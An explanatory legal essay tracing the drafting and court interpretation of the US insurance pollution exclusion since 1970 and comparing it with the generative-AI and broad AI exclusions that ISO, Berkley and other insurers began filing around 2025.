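# The Absolute Pollution Exclusion as a Model for AI Insurance Exclusions

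## How pollution was excluded from general liability insurance

The absolute pollution exclusion, added to the standard American business liability policy in 1986, removes cover for most injury and damage from pollution. Since 2025 insurers have been filing exclusions that remove cover for generative AI or, in the widest versions, for any use of AI. People compare the two because both use very broad wording in ordinary business policies to exclude a liability that insurers found hard to price, and because the pollution exclusion has been litigated for forty years while the AI exclusions are new. Lucas Roberts, an insurance broker, writes in PLUS's *Claims Made Bites* (2025), a blog for professional liability insurers, that the industry now uses "absolute" exclusions for any exposure it is not comfortable with.

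### The policy and the rules for reading it

A commercial general liability (CGL) policy pays for legal claims that other people bring against a business. Coverage A deals with bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B with "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The insurer's basic promise is very broad. In the policies at issue in *Morton Intern. v. General Acc. Ins* (1993), a New Jersey Supreme Court case about decades of mercury discharges into a creek, insurers agreed to pay "all sums which the insured shall become legally obligated to pay as damages" for covered harm. This wording does not list causes, so it covers both a fall on a wet floor and a leaking storage tank unless an exclusion applies. An endorsement, a separate document attached to the policy, can change the exclusions or add new ones.

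Few businesses negotiate this wording. Most of it comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), now a unit of the data company Verisk, which drafts standard forms for insurers to use once state regulators have had the chance to review them. The *California Insurance Code* allows such bodies to write common forms so that buyers can compare policies more easily. The New Jersey judges were more critical of the arrangement. They observed that a typical business rarely sees the form before it has paid the premium, so the regulator's review is about the only time that anyone with an opposing interest looks at the wording.

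When someone sues a business, its liability insurer may have to defend the business and later pay damages. The Illinois Supreme Court states the usual test for the duty to defend in *American States Insurance Co. v. Koloms* (1997). A court compares the complaint with the policy, and the insurer must defend if the alleged facts fall within the policy's coverage, or even potentially within it. The duty to pay damages depends on the outcome of the lawsuit.

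Courts read ambiguous policy wording against the insurer that drafted it, a rule lawyers call *contra proferentem*, and they read exclusions narrowly. But in *Griffith Foods International, Inc. v. National Union Fire Insurance Company* (2026), the Illinois Supreme Court repeated that it "will not strain to find an ambiguity where none exists". The insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, a rule that the California Supreme Court traced back about a hundred years in *Aydin Corp. v. First State Ins. Co.* (1998). But the court held that the policyholder has to prove that a claim fits the "sudden and accidental" exception to the older pollution exclusion.

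Many exclusions exclude coverage for harm "arising out of" something, and many courts read those words to require only some causal connection, a looser test than tort law normally uses to hold a defendant liable. Roberts gives the example of an environmental consultant who failed to find pollutants on land that a client was buying. When the client made a claim, the consultant's insurer refused it under an absolute pollution exclusion, although the consultant had not polluted anything. Roberts attributes this breadth to the phrase "based upon or arising out of". However, ISO's pollution clause does not contain "based upon", and it has contained "arising out of" since 1970, so that phrase was not what changed in 1986.

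### From "accident" to "sudden and accidental"

Before 1966 the standard policy had no pollution clause. It covered harm "caused by accident" but did not define accident. Courts generally read the word broadly. They counted a two-day oil flow and a slow leak of gasoline into a well as accidents, provided the business had neither expected nor intended the injury. In 1966 the industry's drafting bodies replaced "accident" with "occurrence", which expressly included "injurious exposure to conditions". Roberts says that insurers expected the new wording to exclude coverage for firms that knowingly released pollutants. They may have, but one of the drafting bodies also told New Jersey's regulators that the change "eliminates the connotation of suddenness". Coverage now depended on whether the business had expected the damage, so a company could deliberately release waste for years and still be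 covered if it had not foreseen the harm.

By 1970, covering pollution looked expensive. The tanker Torrey Canyon had spilled its oil in 1967, and an offshore well had polluted the coast at Santa Barbara in 1969. The Illinois court's history in *Koloms* also cites Love Canal and Times Beach, but those became national scandals in 1978 and 1982, after the clause was written. The drafters first wrote the exclusion as an endorsement, then moved it into the policy in 1973 as exclusion "f". It removed coverage for injury and damage arising out of the release of listed substances, or of "other irritants, contaminants or pollutants", into land, air or water. It is called the qualified pollution exclusion because it did not apply if the release was "sudden and accidental".

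To get the states' approval for the new clause, insurers told regulators in a standard memorandum that existing policies mostly did not cover pollution anyway, and that the clause "clarifies this situation so as to avoid any question of intent". They sought no change in rates. When the Kansas commissioner asked them to confirm that the current policy covered pollution, they answered that in their opinion it did not. After reading these filings, the New Jersey court called the memorandum's claim about existing coverage "simply untrue" and said that describing such a large cut in coverage as a clarification "comes perilously close to deception". It refused to enforce the clause as written and held that in New Jersey the exclusion would apply only where the policyholder had intentionally released a known pollutant.

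Most of the litigation elsewhere was about the word "sudden." Insurers said it meant abrupt, so the exception preserved coverage only for what the industry called "boom" events. Their best argument was that "accidental" already means unexpected, so "sudden" would be redundant unless it referred to time. Policyholders pointed to dictionaries, which also define "sudden" as unforeseen. Under that definition, a leak could go on for months and still qualify for the exception.

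Coverage depended on whether a court read "sudden" to mean unforeseen or abrupt. In 1975 a New Jersey court found cover for a company after vandals opened its tank valves and let about 14,000 gallons of oil run into a river, because the spill was unforeseen. In 1982 another New Jersey court applied the same approach to a municipal landfill that had seeped into an aquifer, even though the seepage was not abrupt. A federal court in Kansas denied cover for salt brine that a plant had discharged for seventy-five years. Ballard and Manus's *Clearing Muddy Waters*, a law review study of the clause, argues that "sudden" is not the opposite of "gradual". The New Jersey judges took a similar view of the text alone, saying that a release has to begin abruptly but may then last "an instant, a week, or a month". Florida's supreme court withdrew its first opinion on the question and then split 4 to 3,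 as the Law Gazette reported.

### CERCLA and the decision to drop the exception

In 1980 Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), usually called Superfund, to clean up the country's worst hazardous waste sites. Liability under the act is strict, so a party is liable even if it was careful. It is also joint and several, so one party can owe the whole bill if nobody can separate each party's contribution. Finally, it is retroactive, covering waste that companies dumped long before the act. According to GAO's *Pollution Claims Experience of Property/Casualty Insurers* (1991), a survey by Congress's audit office, those liable include present and past owners and operators of a site, everyone whose waste is found there, and some transporters. An average site cost at least $29 million to clean up.

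An occurrence policy covers damage that happened while it was in force, however late the claim arrives, so companies facing retroactive clean-up liability sought coverage under policies they had bought in the 1960s and 1970s. In *AIU Ins. Co. v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County* (1990), which the Environmental Law Reporter summarises, a corporation with more than sixty CGL policies faced claims over 79 disposal sites. The California Supreme Court held that the policies covered clean-up costs. Several federal appeals courts had held that such costs are not "damages", but by 1993 the New Jersey judges described the California view as the clear weight of authority.

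A new exclusion could apply only to new policies, and insurers remained bound by those they had already sold. The policies in *Griffith Foods* date from 1983 to 1985, and the Illinois court was still interpreting their pollution exclusion in January 2026. Roberts reports that an ISO committee recorded the aim of a "total pollution exclusion" in its October 1984 minutes. An endorsement followed in early 1985, and in 1986 the absolute pollution exclusion became part of the standard form.

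Accounts differ on what drove the change. PropertyCasualty360's *A Discourse on the Pollution Exclusion* (2023) attributes it to courts applying the "sudden and accidental" exception to releases that were neither. *Koloms* likewise stresses the cost of litigating those words. Roberts attributes the change mainly to CERCLA. Wolverton's *Responsible for Pollution* (1998), a survey of policyholders' arguments, cites both the litigation and CERCLA.

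The dates suggest that both CERCLA and the court rulings led insurers to replace the older clause. Insurers were certainly losing cases before 1985. Rosenbaum (1983), in *Insurance, Hazardous Waste, and the Courts*, described judges making them pay for pollution that their policies arguably excluded, and predicted that the uncertainty would raise premiums or drive insurers out of the market. But the dispute over "sudden" was most intense in the late 1980s, after the new clause had been introduced. Payouts were also still small in 1985. The four insurers that gave GAO figures for the whole period paid a total of $2.7 million on pollution claims that year, against $51.4 million in 1989. The drafters seem to have been responding to claims they expected. CERCLA determined how large those claims would be, and insurers could see from the rulings on the older clause that they would probably have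 to pay them. Had every court read "sudden" as abrupt, the qualified exclusion would already have kept out most old dump sites, and insurers would have had much less reason to replace it.

Insurers then spent much of their money on lawyers. *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton, Dixon and colleagues, 1992), a study by the research institute RAND, examined spending by insurers and very large industrial firms. It separated clean-up from "transaction costs", the expense of settling who is responsible. *Fixing Superfund* (Dixon, 1994) gives RAND's estimates that transaction costs made up 88 percent of insurers' spending between 1986 and 1989, and 36 percent of the about $11.3 billion spent by all private parties through 1991, or roughly $4 billion. The 88 percent figure comes from early years, when disputes over responsibility had begun but most clean-up work had not. Dixon expected the overall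 private share to end up between 23 and 31 percent.

GAO's survey is consistent with this account, though it was small and GAO warned against generalizing from it. In 1989, nine insurers paid about $106 million on the pollution claims they closed with payment. Ten insurers spent about $158 million that year on legal costs, which included defending policyholders and litigating against them. Thirteen insurers had nearly 50,000 open pollution claims and were in 1,962 lawsuits with their policyholders over coverage.

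### What the 1986 clause contains

Jones, Handler and Clausen (2006), in *What is a Pollutant*, print the 1986 clause together with the stricter "total" endorsement that ISO issued two years later. Beside the older clause they look like this:

| | Qualified exclusion (1970, 1973) | Absolute exclusion (1986) | Total endorsement (1988) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal link | "arising out of" | "arising out of" | harm that would not have occurred "in whole or part but for" the release |
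| Kind of release | discharge, dispersal, release or escape | the same four, "actual, alleged or threatened" | adds seepage and migration |
| Where | into land, air or water | listed premises, waste sites and job sites | anywhere, "at any time" |
| Sudden and accidental release | still covered | excluded | excluded |
| Government clean-up costs | no separate bar | barred | barred in wider terms |

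Because the duty to defend depends on what the complaint alleges, the word "alleged" in the 1986 version lets the insurer refuse to defend a pollution claim as well as refuse to pay damages.

The four release words are unchanged from 1970. *Koloms* treats them as terms of art from environmental law, a point on which courts have split. The definition of "pollutants" is much wider than the everyday meaning. It covers any "irritant or contaminant", whether solid, liquid, gas or heat. Its examples include chemicals, fumes, soot and waste, and "waste" includes material meant for recycling. The drafters also removed the reference to land, air and water, so the text no longer expressly requires the substance to reach the outdoors.

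The list of places narrows that breadth. The clause applies to releases at premises that the policyholder owns, rents or occupies, and at any site that anyone has used for handling, storing or disposing of waste. It also applies to waste while the policyholder, or anyone for whom the policyholder is legally responsible, is transporting or treating it. On a job site, it applies if the policyholder or its contractors brought the pollutants there, or if the job is to test for pollutants or clean them up. A release that fits none of these descriptions stays covered, at least on the wording. Suppose a builder digging foundations on a customer's land breaks the buried oil tank that feeds the customer's heating, and the fumes make a neighbour ill. On that wording, the builder would still be covered, because it does not own the land, did not bring the oil and was not there to clean anything up, and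 oil that the customer is still burning is not waste.

The second half of the clause has no such list and bars any loss, cost or expense arising out of a government direction or request to test for, clean up or neutralize pollutants. If an agency ordered that builder to clean up the soil, the policy would not pay. This part is the most plainly aimed at Superfund and the least disputed. Jones and colleagues quote the law professor Jeffrey Stempel, a critic of broad readings, as saying that policyholders and insurers agree the clause was meant to exclude gradual environmental damage and government-mandated clean-up.

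ISO soon added exceptions. One restored cover for smoke and fumes from a "hostile fire", meaning a fire that gets out of control or spreads beyond where it belongs. Another, in later policies, covers injuries to people inside a building from fumes produced by its heating equipment. Courts can read these exceptions narrowly. A federal appeals court applying Florida law refused to extend the heating exception to carbon monoxide from a water heater, even though the gas had travelled through the heating ducts.

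The exclusion is nicknamed "absolute" because it dropped the "sudden and accidental" exception, though PropertyCasualty360 calls it "nearly" absolute. The total endorsement is closer to absolute. It replaces exclusion "f", drops the list of places, and extends the exclusion of clean-up costs to demands on "any insured or others" and to suits by public authorities. Under it, the builder with the broken tank would also lose cover for the neighbour's illness. Both versions were part of Coverage A, which deals only with bodily injury and property damage, so policyholders could still try to present a pollution claim as a personal injury under Coverage B, one of seven routes that Wolverton lists.

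## How courts have read the pollution exclusion

A builder who breaks a customer's oil tank is still covered under the 1986 clause because of where the spill happened. A landlord whose own building fills with fumes cannot use that argument, because the clause lists premises the policyholder owns. The parties then dispute whether the substance was a "pollutant" and whether it escaped in the sense the clause means. Courts fall roughly into two groups. Some apply the definition as written, to any irritant or contaminant that got out and hurt someone. Others limit the exclusion to traditional environmental pollution, roughly the contamination of land, air or water.

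### Furnace fumes and wasp spray

The leading case for the narrower reading, *Koloms*, began in September 1990, when a furnace in a commercial building in Lincolnshire, Illinois, started giving off carbon monoxide. Six employees of a tenant later sued the owners, Harvey and Nina Koloms, for failing to maintain the furnace. The owners' insurer agreed to defend them for the time being and asked a court to rule that it did not have to. It argued that carbon monoxide is a toxic gas, that it had escaped, and that federal clean air rules list it as a pollutant. The owners accepted that the clause used ordinary words, but argued that insurers had written it to avoid clean-up costs and that a literal reading would remove most of what a CGL policy covers.

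The Illinois Supreme Court agreed that the clause looks "quite specific" on its face, but found it ambiguous when applied to events that nobody would ordinarily call pollution. It used the drafting history to resolve the ambiguity. The court said that insurers wanted to avoid the cost of environmental lawsuits, and that the 1986 revision removed the "sudden and accidental" exception without extending the exclusion to other kinds of harm. The insurer replied that the drafters had also deleted the reference to land, air and water. The court called that phrase redundant because, it said, words like "discharge" already imply a release into the environment. This is the weakest step in the opinion, since drafters who delete a limit usually intend the clause to apply without it. Justice Heiple, dissenting, said the majority was reconstructing the contract instead of construing it.

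The California Supreme Court's *MacKinnon v. Truck Ins. Exch.* (2003) relied less on history. A tenant asked her landlord to get rid of yellow jackets, and the pest control company he hired sprayed the building several times. She died in May 1996. Her parents sued, saying nobody had warned her about the chemicals or moved her out. The landlord's insurer defended him at first and then withdrew, so he settled for $10,000 and sued the insurer. Two lower courts sided with the insurer, but the supreme court reversed them.

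The court started from the policy's basic promise, which leads a buyer to expect cover for ordinary carelessness. An exclusion can remove that cover only if it is "conspicuous, plain and clear". The insurer argued from dictionary definitions that pesticide is a chemical that can irritate and that spraying is a kind of discharge. The court instead looked at how people use the words, searching a news database for sentences containing both "pesticide" and some form of the verb "discharge". Only two of the 246 results described normal pesticide use, both in discussions of insurance or law, and almost all the others were about runoff into soil or water. The court concluded that the exclusion applies to events "commonly thought of as pollution", though it admitted that this phrase was not very precise.

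In a later case, a furniture-stripping business released methylene chloride, a solvent, into a public sewer and seriously injured a man working there. A California appeals court applied *MacKinnon* and found no coverage. The victim was one worker in an enclosed space, much like the tenants in the furnace case, but the California test is whether most people would call the act pollution, and most would call pouring solvent into a sewer pollution.

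### Enforcing the words as written

Florida's supreme court took the opposite view in two cases that it decided together. In one, an architectural engineering firm spilled ammonia from a blueprint machine while moving equipment. The fire department evacuated the building, and people who had breathed the fumes and neighbouring tenants who had lost income made claims against the firm. In the other, a helicopter spraying citrus groves splashed insecticide on two men standing on adjacent land. Justice Grimes (1998), writing for the majority in *Deni Associates of Florida, Inc. v. State Farm*, held that the exclusion applied to both accidents.

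Grimes reasoned that because the policy defines "pollutants", a court should not substitute an environmental engineer's definition. A substance counts as an irritant if it irritated someone in the case at hand, even if it is normally harmless. The words "industrial" and "environmental" do not appear in the clause, and judges cannot add them to improve it. If the text is clear, its history is irrelevant. Grimes also refused to consider what a policyholder would reasonably expect, because doing so would rewrite the contract "and the basis upon which the premiums are charged". Florida's insurance department supported the policyholders on coverage but also opposed the reasonable-expectations doctrine, fearing more litigation. Two of the seven justices would have covered the ammonia spill because they thought the exclusion would otherwise negate the policy's coverage.

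The best argument for the literal reading is that insurers should not have to provide pollution cover if they priced the policy without it. The California judges replied that they saw no evidence that insurers had told buyers or regulators of such a large cut in cover, or had lowered premiums to match. That reply depends on facts that the Florida court would not consider.

In Washington State, a tenant fell ill from fumes after a restoration company applied sealant at her apartment building. Justice Bridge's majority opinion in *Quadrant Corp. v. American States Ins. Co* (2005) denied cover to the building's owners. The vote was 5 to 4, according to *WRF Assists in Insurer Victory in Washington Supreme Court on Absolute Pollution*, a notice from Wiley Rein & Fielding, a law firm that filed a brief in the case. The majority refused to limit the exclusion to "traditional environmental harm".

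Both sides have claimed to be the majority. Grimes wrote in 1998 that a "substantial majority" of courts found the exclusion clear, and the insurers had cited more than 100 cases from 36 other states. Five years later the California judges counted only state supreme courts and listed ten decisions for the narrower reading against five for the literal one. The second count is more informative. A court would deny cover for a poisoned aquifer on either reading, so a long list of such cases is little evidence of how courts treat claims over furnaces and floor sealant. Even the shorter list doesn't divide cleanly. Pennsylvania is on both sides, having excluded fumes from a concrete-curing compound in 1999 and covered lead paint poisoning in 2001. Indiana is listed under the narrower reading because it covered a gasoline leak from a filling station, although most people would call such a leak pollution.

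### The spilled drain cleaner

The standard objection to the literal reading, from a federal appeals court in *Pipefitters v. Westchester Fire* (1992), is that it would exclude ordinary accidents. Suppose a customer in a shop slips on spilled Drano, a drain cleaner, and breaks a hip. Read literally, the exclusion applies, because Drano is a liquid chemical that can irritate, it escaped from its bottle, and the injury arose out of the escape. But the customer fell because the floor was slippery, and spilled water would have done the same. The court's other example was a swimmer who has an allergic reaction to chlorine in a public pool.

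Insurers do not defend these results, but say nobody would deny such a claim. Two industry lawyers quoted by the California Supreme Court responded to the pool example by noting that no reported decision involved a pool. Grimes declined to discuss hypotheticals and said only that Florida courts will not read a policy to reach an absurd result. The California judges thought this made things worse, because if a court adopts a broad rule but promises to avoid absurd results, nobody can tell when it will decline to apply the rule.

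A court can take a middle position by reading the exclusion literally but applying it only when the substance did its harm by being toxic or irritating. The exclusion then doesn't apply to someone who slips on spilled drain cleaner. Washington's supreme court reasoned this way in *Quadrant*. In *Kent Farms v. Zurich* (2000), it had found cover for a claim by a deliveryman who was drenched in diesel fuel because of a faulty valve. It distinguished that case in *Quadrant* because the sealant fumes had injured the tenant through their toxicity. But even with this limit, the exclusion still applies to the swimmer who reacts to chlorine in a pool. It also applies in an example that a federal court put to Hawai‘i's judges, in which a plumber uses chemicals to clear a drain and someone working nearby breathes the fumes.

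| Event | Any irritant that escaped | Only if its toxicity did the harm | Only traditional environmental pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer slips on drain cleaner | excluded | covered | covered |
| Swimmer reacts to pool chlorine | excluded | excluded | covered |
| Worker breathes a plumber's drain chemicals | excluded | excluded | covered |
| Factory emits toxic gas over a town for years | excluded | excluded | excluded |

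The drain cleaner example therefore shows that the literal reading needs some limit, but not that the limit has to be environmental pollution. The chlorine and plumber examples are better evidence for limiting the exclusion to environmental pollution, because they are everyday business accidents of the kind people buy liability insurance for, and the substance does its harm exactly as the definition describes.

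### What insurers told regulators

A Texas insurance regulator raised almost the same example before the clause was in use. At a hearing in October 1985, he described a bottle of Clorox bleach falling off a grocery shelf and a child slipping in the spill, and said he read the new exclusion as removing cover. Liberty Mutual's representative conceded that "it can be read that way", but assured him that nobody would. The representative also told the board that the industry had "overdrafted" the exclusion. *Beware of "Absolutes"* (Masters and Kazanjian, 2001), which argues the policyholders' side, reproduces the exchange and other statements from the period.

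In 1985, ISO wrote a workbook to train insurers' claims staff on the new form. It gives two examples of claims that remain covered, whether the release is sudden or gradual. In the first, chemicals that a policyholder sold to a manufacturer escape during the manufacturer's operations. In the second, a tank that a policyholder installed on someone else's premises leaks. At a New Jersey hearing that December, an ISO manager said of the pollution exclusion, "It is not an absolute exclusion." A vice-president of the insurer Crum & Forster added that a maker of underground storage tanks would still have significant cover for pollution from its products.

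This evidence helps some policyholders more than others. The workbook's examples are about products and off-site work, which the 1986 clause already leaves covered through its list of places, so they help a pesticide manufacturer but not a landlord with a bad furnace. The ISO manager described the change as "a complete on-site emission and partial off-site exclusion", which if anything supports the insurer in *Koloms*. The bleach exchange is more useful to the landlord, because the grocery's spill happened on its own premises and the industry's witness still said the claim would be paid.

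States differ on whether courts will consider any of this. Florida courts will do so only if the text is ambiguous. Louisiana went furthest in the other direction. Its insurance department studied how insurers were using the exclusion and in 1997 warned them to invoke it only against "intentional active industrial polluters". The state's supreme court relied on those findings in 2000 when it limited the total exclusion to environmental pollution.

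A stronger use of such statements is regulatory estoppel. Ordinary estoppel stops someone from going back on a statement after another person has relied on it. A business that never saw the insurers' filings can hardly claim to have relied on them. In *Morton v. General Accident* (1993), New Jersey's supreme court ruled that it was enough that regulators had relied on the filings on the public's behalf, and it held insurers to roughly the scope they had described. Morton still lost, because the court found that the damage was not accidental from the point of view of the companies that had run the plant. Rhode Island's supreme court also held insurers to their earlier statements in a 2000 case.

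Both decisions concerned the older "sudden and accidental" clause. Masters and Kazanjian want courts to treat the 1986 clause the same way, but the argument is harder to make for that clause. In 1970 insurers described a reduction in coverage as a clarification. The 1985 New Jersey hearing was openly about excluding sudden and accidental pollution, so regulators knew they were being asked to approve a reduction. If the industry misled them, it misled them about the extent of that reduction. In *Nav-Its v. Selective* (2005), the New Jersey court did limit the newer clause to traditional environmental pollution.

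One opinion that relies heavily on this history is no longer law. A security guard in Washington, D.C., said that a leaking furnace at an apartment complex had left her with brain damage. In *Richardson v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Company*, Judge Schwelb (2003) set out the regulatory background at length and held that the exclusion did not apply. The full court agreed that September to rehear the question. The parties then settled, and in *Richardson v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Company* (2004), the D.C. Court of Appeals vacated both the majority opinion and the dissent.

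### Starting from the first cause

Policyholders in Washington State have another argument. In his dissent in *Quadrant*, Justice Chambers accused the majority of confusing the event that triggers cover with the damage that follows. He argued that if the event was an ordinary accident, it should not matter that pollutants then caused the injury.

Twelve years later the same court considered the exclusion again in *Xia v. ProBuilders* (2017). Zhaoyun Xia had become ill after buying a newly built house, where an improperly connected water heater exhaust vent was releasing carbon monoxide indoors. The court followed *Quadrant* and agreed that the gas fell within the exclusion. It then applied the efficient proximate cause rule, under which a policy pays if a covered event sets off an unbroken chain of causes, even when a later link is excluded. The policy covered the first link, careless installation.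 The insurer had considered only the gas, and the court held that its refusal to defend the builder was in bad faith.

*Xia* reaches the same result as *Koloms* without defining pollution. Its rule could also narrow the exclusion much further. Most leaks start with someone's carelessness, so a court that always traced the cause back to a bad weld or a missed inspection would leave little of the exclusion in force. The sealant case shows one limit of the rule, because the contractor's work itself released the fumes, which makes a separate, earlier accident harder to find. The rule is also less likely to help policyholders in states that read "arising out of" most broadly, because courts there ask only whether pollution was somewhere in the chain of causes.

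### Greenhouse gases, permits and PFAS

Recent decisions have favoured insurers, including in states that read the exclusion narrowly. The Hawai‘i Supreme Court's *Aloha Petroleum, LTD. v. National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh, PA* (2024) arose from lawsuits in which Honolulu and Maui accused fuel companies of hiding what they knew about climate change. Aloha, a gasoline seller, wanted its liability insurers to defend it. The court adopted the traditional reading, which it said applies when a damaging substance is released into the environment and causes harm because it is there. Greenhouse gases meet that definition. They would also be pollutants under the literal reading, so Aloha could not benefit from any ambiguity.

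Aloha argued that its gasoline was a legal product which customers burned as intended, and that products cover is worthless to a fuel company if it excludes fuel. The judges replied that burning coal is also legal and still causes acid rain. The products cover would still apply if bad gasoline wrecked a customer's engine. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the example in ISO's workbook of chemicals escaping at a customer's plant. But Aloha's policies from 2004 to 2010 carried the total exclusion, which has no list of places, and both sides had agreed that the differences between the clauses did not matter. The court also applied the exclusion to the claim that Aloha had misled the public about emissions, though this is far from a typical pollution claim such as one over a leaking drum. Two policies from 1986 and 1987 had no relevant exclusion, and the court left those to the federal judge.

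*Griffith Foods* raised the question of whether the exclusion applies to emissions allowed by a government permit. Residents of Willowbrook, Illinois, said that a plant sterilizing medical equipment had emitted ethylene oxide for more than 35 years, with the state's permission, and had given them cancer and other diseases. An Illinois appeals court had held in 2011 that permitted emissions might not be "traditional environmental pollution", and a federal trial judge relied on that decision to order the insurer to defend. On appeal, the federal Seventh Circuit asked the Illinois Supreme Court to decide the question.

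In January 2026 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a permit is irrelevant. The clause makes no exception for authorized releases, and the plant would not have needed a permit to emit the gas if it were not pollution. The judges overruled the 2011 decision but left *Koloms* in place, so policies in Illinois still cover harm from a broken furnace but not from a chemical plume. They also noted that insurers sell separate pollution policies. A few weeks earlier, a federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law had reached the same result on ethylene oxide, as Insurance Law Alert's *Third Circuit and Illinois Supreme Court Each Hold That a Pollution Exclusion* (2026) describes. Robert Horkovich, a lawyer for policyholders, told Bloomberg Government's *Insurers Score Decisive Win in Illinois on Pollution Exclusion* that the Illinois court had "missed the boat", because the exclusion was originally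 meant only for intentional pollution. His reading is close to New Jersey's view of the older clause, and the Griffith policies use that clause's wording about land, air and water. But the Illinois judges found that the emissions fell squarely within that wording.

When the case went back to the Seventh Circuit, the companies also argued that the law had been unclear when they first asked for a defence, and that an insurer must defend when cover is in doubt. In March 2026 the court relied on the Illinois Supreme Court's answer to reject this argument and ordered judgment for the insurer. In the court's view, *Koloms* had supported exclusion all along, and asking the state court did not mean that the contrary ruling had been good law in the meantime.

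The same questions come up with PFAS, the long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick coatings and firefighting foam. A factory's discharge of PFAS into a river would fall within Hawai‘i's definition, and after *Griffith Foods* a permit would not exempt it from the exclusion in Illinois. Policyholders have a better chance of coverage under policies old enough to have no pollution exclusion. Marc Mayerson, a lawyer who wrote a commentary on the Hawai‘i Supreme Court's decision, expects CGL policies from the 1960s to cover PFAS contamination that happened in those years.

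## The AI exclusions and how closely they follow the pollution clause

Courts have spent forty years interpreting variants of one industry-wide pollution exclusion. AI exclusions already come in many versions. Of the two that commentators discuss most, ISO's forms change the CGL policy, while the "absolute" exclusion from W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, changes policies that protect a company's managers.

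### ISO's three forms

According to a list of circulars from PropertyCasualty360 (2025), ISO announced in July 2025 that it was submitting new general liability forms to state regulators, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2026. Three of the forms exclude generative AI, and PropertyCasualty360 prints their text. CG 40 47 adds one sentence to Coverage A of the CGL policy, excluding bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI, and one to Coverage B, excluding personal and advertising injury on the same terms. CG 40 48 contains only the Coverage B exclusion, so an insurer can refuse to cover a chatbot's defamatory statements and still cover bodily injuries. CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage under a separate coverage part sold for products and completed work.

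The forms are very short. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), form CG 40 48, takes up less than a page. All three forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses". Text, images, audio, video and code are only examples. "Responses" is probably the broadest word in the definition, since a trained phone menu arguably creates responses too. The definition also depends on what a system can do, so an insurer could argue that it includes a language model that a company uses only to sort invoices.

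In *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions* (Gale, 2025), Joseph Lam, a Verisk vice-president who helped write the forms, explains why they exclude only generative AI. He told Gale that businesses have used other AI for decades, and that customers had told Verisk that generative AI "tends to present unique risks". Gale points out that the exclusions may therefore not apply to biased hiring or lending software.

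An unnamed underwriter quoted in Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) thinks the American endorsements also don't deal effectively with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. However, ISO's definition seems to cover most current agents, because they run on language models that write text and code. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that some insurers have avoided the question by naming autonomous agents in their own definitions.

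### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion and its relatives

Two published accounts of Berkley's form, PC 51380, differ from the form itself on which policies it amends. Carrier Management, a trade magazine, and *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, from the policyholder lawyers' blog Policyholder Pulse, both list directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability. The form lists the directors and officers, employment practices, and fiduciary parts, but not errors and omissions insurance, which pays for professional mistakes. A claim over a discriminatory AI hiring tool would often fall under employment practices insurance, as Jones Day's law firm guide *"A-Eye" on Coverage* notes.

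The date of Berkley's exclusion is also unclear. Carrier Management says it was introduced in 2025, and National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* described it that year as the latest development. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the Financial Times with first reporting the filing in November 2025, although Gale had analysed the wording in October. The form's edition mark is 06-24, which by the usual convention means June 2024. If so, Berkley wrote its clause about a year before ISO filed anything.

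The clause excludes claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" anyone's actual or alleged development, deployment or use of AI. Harrington (2026), in *AI Exclusions*, paraphrases the clause's long list of examples, which includes failing to notice that someone else's content came from AI, training staff badly to use AI, and promises made by a customer-service chatbot. Separate items exclude claims over what a company has said about its AI, breaches of AI laws, and demands that the company investigate or respond to AI's risks.

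Berkley's definition of AI follows one that the OECD, a group of 38 countries, agreed on in 2023 for use in legislation. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Gale thinks even a statistical model might qualify. To show how broad the clause is, Harrington replaces "artificial intelligence" with "computers", and the result would exclude most of what any office does.

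Hamilton Insurance Group's exclusion is narrower in subject, because it applies only to generative AI, but it requires a looser link, because it excludes any claim "in any way involving" that technology. The definition lists ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples, though Google has since renamed Bard. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes a clause with the same causal phrase that applies only to use "by the insured". That limit would preserve cover when a supplier's AI caused the harm. ISO's forms and Berkley's have no such limit.

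Smaller insurers have used odder wording. Gale found that Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". Philadelphia Insurance, in a filing it later withdrew, defined generative AI as the content a tool produces.

### The clauses side by side

| | Pollution clause (1986) | ISO's CG 40 47 (2026) | Berkley's PC 51380 (06-24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | CGL | CGL | directors and officers, employment practices, fiduciary |
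| Causal phrase | "arising out of" | "arising out of" | "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" |
| Defined term | irritants and contaminants | generative AI | almost any AI |
| What has to happen | actual, alleged or threatened discharge, dispersal, release or escape | nothing specified | actual or alleged use, deployment or development |
| Where, or by whom | listed premises, waste sites and job sites | no limit | "any person or entity" |
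| Official demands | clean-up costs excluded | no separate exclusion | demands to investigate or respond to AI risks excluded |
| How it enters the policy | standard text | optional endorsement | the insurer's own endorsement |

ISO's AI exclusions use the same causal phrase as the pollution exclusion, "arising out of", but ISO uses that phrase throughout its forms. The new exclusions for assault and human trafficking in the same 2025 filing also contain it.

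The most important row is the one on what has to happen for the exclusion to apply. The pollution clause requires a harmful substance and some form of release. Policyholders have won cases on both points, by arguing that a substance was not a "pollutant" in the ordinary sense or that spraying for wasps is not a "discharge". ISO's AI forms have no equivalent of "discharge" for courts to interpret, because the harm only has to arise out of the technology.

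The definitions also differ in whether they refer to harm. A pollutant is by definition something that irritates or contaminates, so a court can ask whether it did harm in that way. ISO defines generative AI, a general-purpose tool, by what it makes and doesn't mention any danger. A business can often tell whether it handles solvents or fuel, but it may not know which of its ordinary office programs now contain a language model.

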